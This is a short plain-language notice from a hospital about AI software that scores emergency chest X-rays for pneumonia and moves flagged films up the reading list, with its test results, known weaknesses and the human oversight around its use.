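> This software scores each adult chest X-ray from the emergency department for pneumonia, and moves films that score 0.50 or more up the radiologists' reading list. Radiologists will still read every film. The software was trained on labelled films from other hospitals, and nobody can say in medical terms why it gave a particular film its score. The hospital tested it on 2,780 patients without letting it affect their care. It flagged 125 of the 139 patients who had pneumonia and missed 14. It also flagged 396 patients who didn't have pneumonia, so about three in four flags were wrong. It missed about one in five pneumonias on films from portable machines, so radiologists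 will read all of those films early. The hospital has not tested whether the software helps doctors make better decisions or how well it finds other diseases. A flag is not a diagnosis, and a film without a flag may still show pneumonia or something else serious. A named consultant radiologist is responsible for the software, and the radiologist on duty can switch it off at any time. The hospital will count missed pneumonias every three months and stop using the software if there are 20 or more.
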